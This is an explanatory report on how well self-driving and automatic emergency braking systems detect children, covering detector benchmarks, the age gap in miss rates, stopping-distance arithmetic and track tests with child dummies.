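# How reliably self-driving systems detect children and other rare road hazards

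## How a car detects a person, and what a detection score measures

A self-driving system is a set of sensors and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle with little or no human action. Some are optional features in privately owned cars. Others run robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. The largest American robotaxi operator is Waymo, a sister company of Google. Self-driving systems cope well with ordinary traffic, but their reliability is harder to establish for rare hazards. A rare hazard is a situation in which one error can kill and which cars seldom encounter, so engineers have little data on it for training and testing the software. The usual example is a child running out from between parked cars. Others are a stopped school bus, a person under the vehicle and a flooded lane.

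### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering body, defines six levels of driving automation in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system may steer and brake at the same time, but a human must watch the road and remains the driver. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is this kind of driver assistance, despite its name. From Level 3 upward, the software is called an automated driving system (ADS) and does the whole driving task, though a Level 3 system may still prompt a human to take over. A Level 4 system, the kind in today's robotaxis, needs no human driver as long as it stays within its "operational design domain", the engineering term for the roads, speeds, weather and times in which it may drive.

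A car's level of automation depends on which feature is switched on, and a driver who stops paying attention is still the driver. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from an education campaign, says that at Level 2 and below you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, tells consumers that every car now on sale in the United States needs its driver's full attention. When driver-assistance software misses a pedestrian, the driver is supposed to catch the error, but a driverless car has nobody on board with that job.

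Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes by itself when a collision is imminent. SAE leaves it out of the automation levels because it acts only for a moment, and NHTSA places such interventions at Level 0, but both treat the human as the driver.

### From sensor to brake pedal

Suppose a girl one metre tall steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead of a car. A camera records her as a patch of pixels, whose colour and texture help to tell a child from a fire hydrant. But it needs light and does not measure distance directly. Lidar sends out laser pulses, times their return and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points. Waymo's *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads* gives a range of up to 300 metres for the lidar on the company's previous generation of vehicles. Lidar's picture is coarser than a camera's and has no colour. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. It works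 in fog and darkness but gives only a blurred outline of a body.

Companies use different mixes of these sensors. Waymo's current vehicles carry 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, Electrek reports, down from 29 cameras and five lidars in the previous generation. Tesla uses cameras alone; its chief executive, Elon Musk, called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019. When Fortune (2025) asked Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo whether a camera-only system was safe enough for public roads, he would not answer directly and pointed out that there are no common safety measures for comparing the two companies statistically.

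Software then has three jobs, which a Waymo researcher set out in a 2025 talk summarised by AI Engineer, a conference organiser. Perception works out what is around the car now, prediction forecasts what will be there next, and planning chooses how to steer and accelerate. For the girl at the kerb, perception has to put a box around her, label it "pedestrian", estimate her position and speed, and follow her from one frame to the next. Prediction has to estimate whether she will stop or keep running, and planning has to slow the car in time.

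A failure at any of these steps can lead to a collision. A parked van may block every sensor's view of a child until she is in the lane, a problem engineers call occlusion. Perception may receive a clear signal but report nothing, or report an "unknown object", for which the software may then forecast no movement. Prediction may wrongly forecast that a correctly labelled child will wait. Planning may brake too late despite a correct forecast, or make the wrong move after an impact. A detection score measures only the perception step, usually on single images, so a good score doesn't prove that a car is safe. Poor detection is still serious, because prediction and planning cannot account for a person whom perception has not reported.

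Not every system uses a separate program for each of the three jobs. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" neural networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Thirumalai told Axios that purely end-to-end systems did not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo uses a hybrid. One component, the "Sensor Fusion Encoder", merges camera, lidar and radar data over time for quick reactions, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025). A second component, a vision-language model (a model that handles both images and text), interprets strange scenes. Such models are too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space on their own, Waymo (2026) acknowledges, so the fast component has to respond to a child who appears suddenly. An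 end-to-end network must still do all three jobs, but an outside investigator will find it harder to tell which one went wrong.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Researchers score a detector on a benchmark, a fixed set of images in which annotators have drawn a box around each pedestrian. The detector produces its own boxes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A box counts as a hit if it overlaps a true box closely enough. Researchers measure overlap by "intersection over union", which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The common threshold for pedestrians is 0.5, and *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) uses it.

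If an adult's true box measures 50 by 100 pixels and a detector places a box of the same size 10 pixels too far left, the boxes share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000. The overlap is 0.67, and the benchmark counts a hit. If a child's true box measures 25 by 50 pixels, the same 10-pixel error leaves 750 shared pixels out of 1,750. The overlap is then 0.43, and the benchmark records a miss plus a false alarm. A real car might well have braked for that misplaced box, so a miss on a benchmark is not necessarily a miss on the road.

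The miss rate is the share of real people the detector fails to report, or misses divided by the sum of hits and misses. False alarms are usually counted per image. In the invented example below, ten images contain four adults and one child, and the detector returns seven boxes, listed from highest to lowest confidence.

| Confidence | What is in the box | Result | People found so far | Correct boxes so far |
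|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | adult | hit | 1 of 5 | 1 of 1 |
| 0.90 | adult | hit | 2 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| 0.70 | litter bin | false alarm | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.60 | adult | hit | 3 of 5 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.40 | adult | hit | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.20 | shadow | false alarm | 4 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
| 0.10 | child | hit | 5 of 5 | 5 of 7 |

Engineers set a confidence threshold, and the software discards any box that scores below it. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector finds three of the five people, a miss rate of 40%, and produces 0.1 false alarms per image. At 0.3, the miss rate falls to 20% and the false alarm rate stays the same. The one person it still misses is the child, so the miss rate is zero for adults and 100% for children.

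Average precision summarizes the whole table in one number. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct. At the five hits it is 1, 1, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.71, and the mean of these values, 0.85, is the average precision. (Benchmarks differ in how they smooth these values, and some, such as the widely used COCO, also average over several overlap thresholds.) This score does not depend on the threshold the car will actually use, and it does not show that the person at the bottom of the list is a child. Pedestrian researchers often prefer the log-average miss rate, a geometric mean of nine miss rates taken between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image, but it also combines results across thresholds and people. To see differences between groups, researchers can calculate the miss rate separately for each group, as *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) does for pedestrians in different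 poses and with different parts of the body out of view. They can compare children with adults in the same way.

Benchmarks also leave some people out. The standard "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, a collection of street scenes, counts only people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025; the paper dates from 2022) lists ten published detectors with log-average miss rates of 9 to 11% on that subset and 33 to 53% for people less than 65% visible. Newer detectors may do better, but the gap shows how much a headline score depends on which people the test counts.

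### Misses against phantom braking

Lowering the confidence threshold makes a detector miss fewer people but raise more false alarms, and a car that acts on a false alarm brakes hard for no reason. Drivers call this phantom braking. It can cause rear-end collisions and make owners want to switch the system off. NHTSA has treated it as a possible safety defect. A list on the website RecallCheck includes a 2015 investigation into "False Positive Automated Braking" in the Jeep Grand Cherokee.

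Feifel and colleagues measured how many false detections result when a detector's threshold is set to miss as few nearby pedestrians as possible. They trained 44 detectors and looked only at clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres, the distance they estimated a car at 30 km/h would need to stop. For each detector, they chose the highest threshold that gave the lowest miss rate for these pedestrians. Even in the best case, there were 0.48 "ghost" detections per image, which are boxes unrelated to any person. At 7.5 images a second, the camera rate in *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017), that would be three or four ghosts every second. With the threshold at 0.01, close to the minimum, seven of the 44 detectors still missed a nearby pedestrian.

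The experiment used single images, but a car can discard most false detections by waiting to see whether a box persists over several frames or whether lidar also detects something there. Waiting leaves less time and distance to brake. How much evidence the system should require before braking also depends on who is driving. A manufacturer of emergency braking can set a high threshold, assuming that the human will usually brake first, whereas a robotaxi has no driver to step in if it ignores a weak detection.

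Feifel and colleagues also found that the detector with the best standard score was not clearly the best at close range when they counted only ghosts as false alarms. This is because the standard score mostly reflects people farther away, whom the car has more time to avoid. Of the clearly visible pedestrians in the CityPersons images, 348 stood within the 22-metre zone and 1,269 beyond it.

### Why a small body gives less signal

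The height of a person in an image follows from geometry. If *f* is the focal length of the lens, *H* the person's height, *D* the distance, *S* the height of the sensor chip and *N* the number of pixel rows on it, then

height in pixels = (*f* × *H* × *N*) / (*D* × *S*).

Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, calculated how tall people appear to a thermal camera with 480 rows of pixels. At 50 metres, an adult of 1.75 metres is 28.8 pixels tall and a child of one metre is 16.5. A sharper camera gives both more pixels, but the ratio stays the same. The child must be within about 29 metres to appear as tall as the adult at 50. The child is also narrower, and with an adult's proportions would fill only about a third as many pixels as the adult at the same distance.

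The standard CityPersons subset includes only people at least 50 pixels tall. In the dataset's images, an adult at 22 metres is about 190 pixels tall, so an adult falls below the minimum at roughly 80 metres and a one-metre child at a little under 50. Between those distances, the benchmark includes adults but not small children. This omission matters more on fast roads, because in town a car can stop in less than 50 metres on a dry road.

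Lidar has the same difficulty. Its beams spread apart with distance, and fewer of them hit a small body than a large one. With a roadside lidar, *MR-LiDAR* (2026) found that a bicycle at 20 metres returned about as many points as a car at 40. A few points may show that something is there but not what it is. *MODISSA* (2021), using an older 64-beam lidar, could recognise pedestrians reasonably well only up to 22 metres. Beyond that it could still detect obstacles and movement, but telling one type of object from another became increasingly difficult. Today's denser sensors extend these distances, but a small body still becomes hard to detect at a shorter distance than a large one. Small children are also harder to see on a street of parked cars, because a toddler is too short to show above a bonnet as an adult would.

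### How much road the car needs

Whether a detection comes in time depends on the stopping distance:

*d* = *v*·*t* + *v*² / 2*a*

Here *v* is the car's speed, *t* is the delay between the first usable signal and the brakes acting, and *a* is the deceleration. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s² (hard braking on a dry road), a car travelling at 25 mph (11.2 m/s) covers 5.6 metres before the brakes act and 8.9 metres while braking, about 15 metres in all. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), it covers 8.9 metres before the brakes act and 22.8 metres while braking, about 32 metres in all. A 60% increase in speed more than doubles the stopping distance because the braking part grows with the square of speed.

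If a child appears 15 metres ahead, the car travelling at 25 mph stops just short of her, while the car travelling at 40 mph is still doing about 34 mph when it reaches her. Waiting another 0.3 seconds to confirm a detection adds 3.4 metres to the stopping distance at 25 mph and 5.4 metres at 40 mph. A slippery road adds far more. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, the value Feifel and colleagues assumed, the stopping distance becomes about 27 metres at 25 mph and 63 metres at 40 mph.

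The formula also shows the limit of what any detector can do. If a child first comes into view 10 metres ahead, a car with these brakes and this delay can stop in time only if it is travelling slower than about 20 mph. Above that speed, even perfect detection can only reduce the speed of impact. To avoid the collision, the planning software must have slowed the car beside the parked cars before the child came into view.

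### Investigations after a failure

Two US federal bodies investigate such failures, with different powers. NHTSA looks for defects across a model or fleet, using owners' complaints, manufacturers' data and the crash reports that companies must file. According to its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), staff begin with a preliminary evaluation, in which they demand information from the manufacturer and judge whether it points to an unreasonable risk. If they need more tests or analysis, they move to an engineering analysis. An open investigation therefore means only that NHTSA suspects a defect. In a recall, the manufacturer formally declares a safety defect and repairs it for free, today often with a software update. It must report the defect within five working days of when it knew or should have known of it. NHTSA can order a recall, but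 manufacturers usually act before it makes a formal finding, and many recalls begin without any investigation. If NHTSA later doubts that the repair or the notice to owners was adequate, it opens a recall query. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives targets of eight months for a preliminary evaluation, 18 for an engineering analysis and eight for a recall query. Government auditors found that 33 of 35 sampled investigations from 2018 to 2021 had missed the shorter deadlines then in force, Motor1 reported. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigates individual accidents, but only significant ones on the roads. It determines the probable cause, usually within 12 to 24 months according to its *The Investigative Process*, and issues safety recommendations to manufacturers, regulators and others, but cannot enforce them.

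## Pedestrian detectors tested on children

NHTSA and the NTSB investigate vehicles already on the road, but researchers can look for weaknesses earlier by scoring detectors separately on children and adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) did this for the 24 best methods on a leading benchmark of the time, and all 24 missed children more often than adults. Neural networks have since replaced many of those methods, which relied on hand-designed image features. The best-known test of the neural networks is *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), in which Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images and compared their miss rates by age, sex and skin tone.

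The images came from four collections: CityPersons (1,525 images), the daytime and night-time parts of EuroCity Persons (2,427 and 2,126), and BDD100K, an American set (2,233). None had age labels, so two annotators judged from each person's build whether the person was a child or an adult, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. The annotators agreed closely on age, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.83 and 0.93. The team produced 20,115 labels for age, 16,070 for sex and 3,513 for skin tone, the last from BDD100K alone.

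The annotators used only the "reasonable" subset of larger, mostly visible people. The test therefore includes children who are easy to see in a photograph, but not those half hidden by parked cars.

### The gap, detector by detector

On average, the detectors missed about 44% of the children and 24% of the adults. Li and colleagues give the difference as 20.14%, meaning percentage points. The detectors missed children at nearly twice the adult rate.

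The table shows results from a check in which the team kept every child but only a random 80% of the adults. This hardly changes the average gap (20.3 points). The last column gives the gap from the paper's first version.

| Detector | Type | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (points) | Gap in first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | general-purpose | 12.7% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 26.1 |
| RetinaNet | general-purpose | 14.2% | 44.3% | 30.1 | 28.0 |
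| Faster R-CNN | general-purpose | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN | general-purpose | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.5 | 22.9 |
| ALFNet | pedestrian-specific | 36.4% | 53.5% | 17.1 | 16.9 |
| CSP | pedestrian-specific | 37.5% | 50.4% | 12.9 | 12.7 |
| MGAN | pedestrian-specific | 33.2% | 46.5% | 13.4 | 13.0 |
| PRNet | pedestrian-specific | 44.4% | 61.3% | 16.9 | 16.6 |

Sampling error cannot explain gaps this large. The set contains 591 children, so a miss rate of 26% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. In the first version, the miss rate was higher for children in all 32 pairings of a detector with a dataset, and 30 of the differences were statistically significant.

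General-purpose detectors find many kinds of object, from traffic lights to people, while pedestrian-specific detectors use extra knowledge about people, such as which part of a body is visible. The miss rate was higher for children than for adults by an average of about 26 percentage points in the general-purpose models and 15 in the pedestrian-specific ones. The pedestrian-specific models missed between 47% and 61% of children, and their gap was narrower only because they also missed many adults, so it does not show that they are safer for children. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN missed the fewest children but had the widest relative gap, with a miss rate for children about five times that for adults.

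Some of the difference between the two groups may come from the confidence threshold. *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, which tested several of the same designs on other images, found that ALFNet's overall miss rate rose from 7% with no threshold to 61% at a threshold of 0.75, while Cascade R-CNN's rose only from 1% to 11%. A model that gives low confidence values can miss many people at a threshold that suits another model. Li and colleagues also could not assign false alarms to age groups, so their miss rates don't show how many false alarms each detector produced along with its correct detections.

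The obvious explanation is size, for the geometric reasons already given. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues found that the boxes around children and the boxes around people the detectors missed both tended to be small. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model trained mostly on adults may also handle a child's proportions badly, even at close range. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare children with adults who appear equally tall in the image.

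The team also checked whether the scarcity of children in the test images had distorted the result. They randomly discarded adults until only 20% remained, and the gap barely changed. This rules out one statistical artefact, but it doesn't show whether the detectors had seen too few children in training, because the team used models that others had already trained.

Poor light and weather explain little of the gap. In the journal version, the gap averages between 18 and 21 points at all three levels of image contrast, which casts doubt on the team's suggestion that software could reduce unfairness by brightening images and raising their contrast. The first version reported a wider average gap at night (27 points, against 22 by day), but its night percentages correspond to only 71 children. The evidence on rain is even weaker. Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce the bias, as three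 of the four pedestrian-specific models no longer showed a significant age gap in rain. Yet the average gap was 21.6 points in rain and 21.3 without it. The child miss rates in rain are all multiples of 5%, as would be expected with a sample of 20 children, and a sample that small often fails to give a significant result even when the gap is real.

### What the revision changed

King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (August 2023) reported that detection was almost 20% more accurate for adults than for children, and just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned than for dark-skinned pedestrians. Only the finding about children remained after the study was revised.

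Two of the eight detectors raised the average skin-tone gap in the first version. YOLOX missed dark-skinned pedestrians more often than light-skinned ones by 31 percentage points and RetinaNet by 28, while the other six showed differences of less than four points, some in the opposite direction. In the journal version, the average gap is 0.44 points. YOLOX missed 39% of dark-skinned pedestrians in the first version but fewer than 5% at every contrast level in the journal version. The gap between women and men stayed at about one point overall, although the team still reports that detectors miss more women at night. The age gap rose slightly, from 19.67 to 20.14 points.

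In the tables of both versions of *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), the child miss rates for the four pedestrian-specific models are identical to the second decimal place. The rates for the four general-purpose models fell by between 2 and 10 points. The team seems to have rerun or rescored those four on the same children, and the 7.5% skin-tone gap disappeared in the process. The abstract, revised in April 2024, singles out age. The abstract of a June 2025 conference talk, *Bias behind the Wheel Fairness Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), repeats the 20.14 figure and does not claim a skin-tone gap.

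### How an overall score hides children

The 591 children make up 2.9% of the people with age labels, so they have little effect on a detector's overall miss rate. Faster R-CNN's overall miss rate works out to 5.8%. It would be 5.2% if the detector found children as reliably as adults, and 8.0% if it missed every child. A developer who compares detectors by overall miss rate could therefore mistake one that misses every child for a slightly weaker model.

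The problem can't be measured on most datasets, because their annotators didn't record which pedestrians were children. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) reports that three common pedestrian datasets, PIE, JAAD and Caltech, lack this information. It identifies only one public dataset, BGVP, that labels children, elderly people and wheelchair users. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) notes that KITTI and Waymo's public dataset have labels for only three common classes of object.

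nuScenes, a widely used set of camera and lidar recordings, has the labels but the standard benchmark does not use them. Its annotators marked adults, children, police officers and construction workers separately. For scoring, the benchmark merges all four into one class, "pedestrian", in which adults far outnumber everyone else. It leaves out strollers altogether. Ma and colleagues say that this grouping "masks the challenge" of detecting children.

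The argument for scoring adults and children together is that a car must avoid both, so detecting a child matters more than labelling her correctly. The label still matters if the software is supposed to take more care around children, a question that arose over Cruise's robotaxis in 2023. The larger objection is that a combined score also hides how many children the detector missed entirely.

### Newer detectors

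The eight models date from 2015 to 2021, and several generations have followed. Newer studies address parts of the same question, but the one closest to the original test, *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, does not examine age. It compared three variants of YOLOv12, released in 2025, with five older pedestrian detectors on 194,909 people. Cascade R-CNN, one of the oldest designs in the comparison, had the lowest miss rate and the smallest differences between poses. A later release date is therefore poor evidence that a detector has closed the gap for children.

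Two papers from 2026 try to build better detectors for young people, but neither tests a car's software. *LTV-YOLO* presents a small thermal-camera model for detecting young pedestrians in bad weather and darkness. It argues that standard detectors may struggle with children because ordinary datasets have no age labels and often show few young people. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* describes retraining five detectors, including YOLOv12, on the BGVP images, but its purpose is to give slow or vulnerable pedestrians more time at traffic lights.

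Ma and colleagues provide the most useful update, though they use a different measure, average precision on a scale of 0 to 100. They retrained detectors published between 2021 and 2026, which use cameras, lidar or both, on all 18 nuScenes classes, with "child" as a separate class. CenterPoint, a lidar detector from 2021, scored 0.1 on children. CCF, a 2026 detector that combines camera and lidar, averaged 79.8 on the common classes and 9.2 on the rare ones. The team's own method takes an object's position from lidar and, where the two sensors disagree, its label from a separate camera detector. It averaged 80.7 on the common classes and 29.2 on the rare ones, and scored 89.2 on adults and 32.1 on children.

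These scores penalize wrong labels as well as missed objects, so they are not miss rates. A detector that puts a box in the right place but labels a child as an adult loses credit. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the camera detector's output with the true image boxes and labels, and the score for rare classes rose from 29.2 to 73.6. The lidar detector must already have located most of the rare objects, so wrong labels account for much of the low score. Common classes reached 85.9 under the same conditions, which suggests that lidar still locates rare objects somewhat less well. The rare group also includes objects such as strollers and debris, so the experiment does not give a miss rate for children.

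The 20-point gap remains the most direct measurement, but it comes from tests of an older generation of camera detectors. The newer results show that children are still hard to recognise, though they don't measure how many children a current detector would miss.

### Do commercial cars share the gap?

Jie Zhang, the King's College member of the team, told King's College London that manufacturers keep their detection software secret but usually build it on the same open-source systems that the team tested, so "we can be quite sure" that it has the same bias. Li and colleagues note that Apollo, the driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, uses detectors from the YOLO family, which includes YOLOX, one of the detectors the team tested.

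That link is weak. Two companies can start from the same open-source design and train it on different images, and a company that knows about the problem can collect more images of children. The secrecy Zhang describes also prevents outsiders from checking her premise. A car also captures many images of the same child in a row, not just a single photograph, and many cars carry radar or lidar as well. The nuScenes experiment suggests that lidar can often locate a body that the software cannot identify.

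Children's smaller bodies give any camera or lidar less signal, regardless of the software. It is therefore reasonable to expect any system to detect children less reliably than adults, with a larger gap in cars that rely on cameras alone, such as Tesla's, than in those that also use lidar, such as Waymo's. But the 20-point gap cannot be assumed to apply to either company's cars. The university's headline about "driverless cars" went further than the experiment, which did not include a car. A manufacturer could show how large the gap is in its own system by publishing miss rates for children and adults at each distance, and Zhang has called for more openness of this kind.

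### From one image to a whole encounter

Two detectors with the same benchmark score can differ greatly in how often they miss a child throughout a car's approach. Suppose each misses 20% of children in single images, and a camera takes ten images of a child as the car approaches. If the first detector's errors are independent from image to image, the chance that it misses the child in all ten is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If the second detector's errors depend entirely on the child, so that it always detects four children in five and never detects the fifth, the chance is 20%.

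Reality lies somewhere between, and a little algebra shows how much depends on where. Let each of *k* encounters have its own miss rate, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, with independent errors within the encounter. The chance of missing a child in all *n* frames, averaged over the encounters, is then

(*p*₁ⁿ + *p*₂ⁿ + … + *p*ₖⁿ) / *k*.

A benchmark of single images measures only the average of the *p* values. Raising them to the tenth power makes the small ones negligible, so the few children who are hardest to detect face almost all the danger.

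| How an average miss rate of 20% might arise | Chance of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| Each child has the same 20% miss rate | 1 in 10 million |
| Half the children have a miss rate of 40%, the rest zero | 1 in 19,000 |
| One child in ten has a miss rate of 90%, the rest about 12% | 1 in 29 |
| One child in five has a miss rate of 100%, the rest zero | 1 in 5 |

There is good reason to doubt the first row, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and whatever confused the detector in one is usually still there in the next. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* found that detectors did worse on people who were seen from the side, had their legs together or had their lower bodies hidden. At a threshold of 0.5, the miss rate for people with a hidden ankle was about 9 percentage points higher for Cascade R-CNN and 31 points higher for ALFNet. A child standing side-on behind a car's bumper, waiting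 to cross, may have all three traits for a second or more. The experiment used single images, so it shows that the causes of error can last but not how often a detector misses the same person repeatedly.

A run of misses can also end because the child changes posture, as when she starts to run, or because the car gets closer. Her height in the image doubles as the car covers half the distance to her, so a detector that missed her at 40 metres may well find her at 20. If a child steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, the car is already too close for a later detection to help.

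Far fewer than ten misses in a row can also cause a collision. At 7.5 images a second, ten frames last 1.3 seconds. A car travelling at 25 mph covers about 15 metres in that time, which is its stopping distance on a dry road. Even scattered misses can make the car travel farther before braking if the software waits for several detections in a row. Under a hypothetical rule requiring three in a row, with Faster R-CNN's miss rates and independent errors, the detector would confirm an adult within the first three frames 85% of the time and a child 40% of the time. Confirming the child would take 2.3 frames longer on average, or about 0.3 seconds.

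Adding sensors, like adding frames, helps less if the misses are correlated. If a camera and a lidar each miss 20% of children independently, both miss the same child 4% of the time. If both fail on the same small, half-hidden children, that can rise to 20%. To find out whether the combined system detects children in time, researchers would need recordings of the car's whole approach to each child. They could then compare the car's distance from the child when its software began detecting her continuously with the car's stopping distance.

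## Track tests of automatic braking with child dummies

In a track test, a test driver steers a production car towards a pedestrian dummy, and instruments record whether the car stops in time. The result depends on the sensors, software and brakes together, so it reflects performance on the road better than a miss rate on photographs does. The tests described here cover automatic emergency braking (AEB) in cars with a human driver, not robotaxis.

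### How a test works

*Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019) describes tests of four 2019 saloon cars by the American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs. The child dummy was 45 inches (1.14 metres) tall and 12 inches wide, the size of a typical seven-year-old. The adult dummy was 71 inches tall and 20 inches wide. Both had swinging legs and reflected radar and infrared light roughly as a person does. Each rode on a flat motorised platform, and light barriers along the track timed its movement so that a car that failed to brake would hit the dummy with the middle of its bumper.

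For the child test, AAA parked two saloons five feet apart beside the test lane. The dummy came out between them at 3.1 mph, which AAA calls a typical running speed for a child, although the adult dummy walked at the same speed. A child who ran faster would leave the car less time to react. The driver kept the car within half a mile per hour of the test speed and did not touch the brake pedal. The tests took place in daylight on a dry track with clean sensors, so conditions favoured the cars.

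Each car made at least four runs at 20 mph, and a fifth if it displayed a warning in any of the first four. AAA tested a car at 30 mph only if it had braked in at least three runs. AAA set no pass mark, though other testers do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, has graded pedestrian braking from "superior" down to "no credit". A legal standard can go further and forbid any contact with the dummy.

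### Four cars in 2019

The cars hit the child dummy in 17 of 19 runs (89%) at 20 mph. At 30 mph, the two cars that qualified hit it in all ten runs.

| Car (2019 model) | Adult in the open, 20 mph: collisions avoided | Child from between parked cars, 20 mph: collisions avoided | What the car did in the child runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Warned every time, on average 1.0 second before impact, but barely braked |
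| Honda Accord | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Hit the child at 7, 11 and 20 mph in the other three runs |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Warned in three runs, on average 0.12 seconds before impact |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 0 of 4 | Gave no warning and did not brake |

The parked cars hid the child until 1.5 to 2 seconds before the collision, which made the test hard but not impossible. At 20 mph, a car travels 13.4 metres in 1.5 seconds and needs about 10 metres to stop, given the half-second delay and hard braking assumed earlier. At 30 mph, it travels 20.1 metres and needs about 19.6, which leaves a margin of about half a metre.

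A human driver would have done little better. AAA cites research that an alert driver needs at least 1.5 seconds to move a foot to the brake when something unexpected happens. A driver expected to correct the software's errors would therefore have at most half a second to brake in this scenario, and possibly no time at all.

The Malibu and the Camry failed in different ways. The Malibu's software detected a hazard early enough to display a warning, but the car slowed by no more than about 3 mph before impact. The Camry showed no sign of having detected the child dummy. A count of collisions doesn't show this difference, but the Camry may need a better detector and the Malibu a different rule for when to brake.

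The test also can't show how much the child dummy's size contributed to the poor results, because the adult dummy crossed in the open while the child came from behind a car. Toyota warned in its manual that the system might miss people who ran out from behind a vehicle. To isolate the effect of size, AAA would have had to send the adult dummy out from between the same parked cars.

### What a clean score proves

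The Camry stopped for the adult five times out of five. Let *p* be its true failure rate in that scenario. If the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For five runs, the bound is 45%. A car that hit the adult in 45% of encounters would still avoid the adult in all five runs about one time in twenty. For a larger number of runs *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

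| Runs without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

To show a failure rate below 1%, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure in a single scenario. Two dummies, three speeds, two levels of light and two sets of clothing make 24 scenarios, which would require 7,200 runs. Every failed run can damage the car and the dummy, which is why AAA limited the number of tests it ran at 30 mph. The same statistics apply to miles driven on public roads, including Waymo's.

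The Camry avoided all five collisions with the adult and none of the four with the child. If the scenario had made no difference, the chance of all four failures falling in the child runs would have been 1 in 126. These runs show that the child scenario was harder for this car, but five runs are far too few to show that the car was reliable with adults.

The calculation also assumes that repeat runs are independent, but on a track they hardly are. The same car meets the same dummy on the same surface, often in the same light, so the results are correlated, like those from neighbouring video frames. Five successful runs are evidence of how the car handles that exact encounter, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle a child in a different coat on a cloudy day.

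The 89% figure, by contrast, averages four models, and the Accord accounted for both avoided collisions. AAA wrote that the cars differed too much to support conclusions about such systems in general. The figure describes those four cars in that scenario, and another model could have done far better.

### Braking in the dark

IIHS's *New ratings address pedestrian crashes* (2019) reports more favourable results than AAA's. Nine of 11 small SUVs earned one of the top two grades in IIHS's first round of pedestrian ratings. IIHS tested different models by a different procedure, so its results don't contradict AAA's, and both organisations found that automatic braking was weak at night. When AAA drove its four cars at an adult dummy at 25 mph in the dark, none avoided a single collision.

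IIHS began to rate night performance in 2022. It used only adult dummies because fewer children die in night-time pedestrian crashes, according to The Drive's *Most cars pedestrian safety systems fail in the dark*. The dummy was either crossing the road or at the roadside, and IIHS tested the vehicles with both low and high beams. Of 23 cars, SUVs and small pickups, only four earned "superior", and 12 earned "basic" or "no credit". IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports that eight of those 12 had one of the top two grades in daylight. The worst vehicles barely slowed or did not slow at all in several scenarios, according to Claims Journal (2022).

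Differences in equipment explained some of the variation in results. Toyota's Camry and Highlander were among the top four vehicles, while its Tacoma pickup got no credit. Toyota told Reuters that the Tacoma's system could not detect pedestrians at night, according to Insurance Journal's *Vehicle Pedestrian Safety Systems Struggle to See in the Dark* (2022).

Crash records are consistent with the track tests. IIHS found that pedestrian AEB cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but made no difference at night on unlit roads. About three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen at night.

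Braking in the dark has since improved. AAA repeated its 25 mph night test with newer versions of the same four models, and they avoided 60% of collisions, up from zero, according to its *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025). AAA's figure counts collisions, and a car can detect a pedestrian and still hit them, as the 2019 Malibu did. Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) may therefore be wrong to describe the remaining 40% as failures to detect the dummy.

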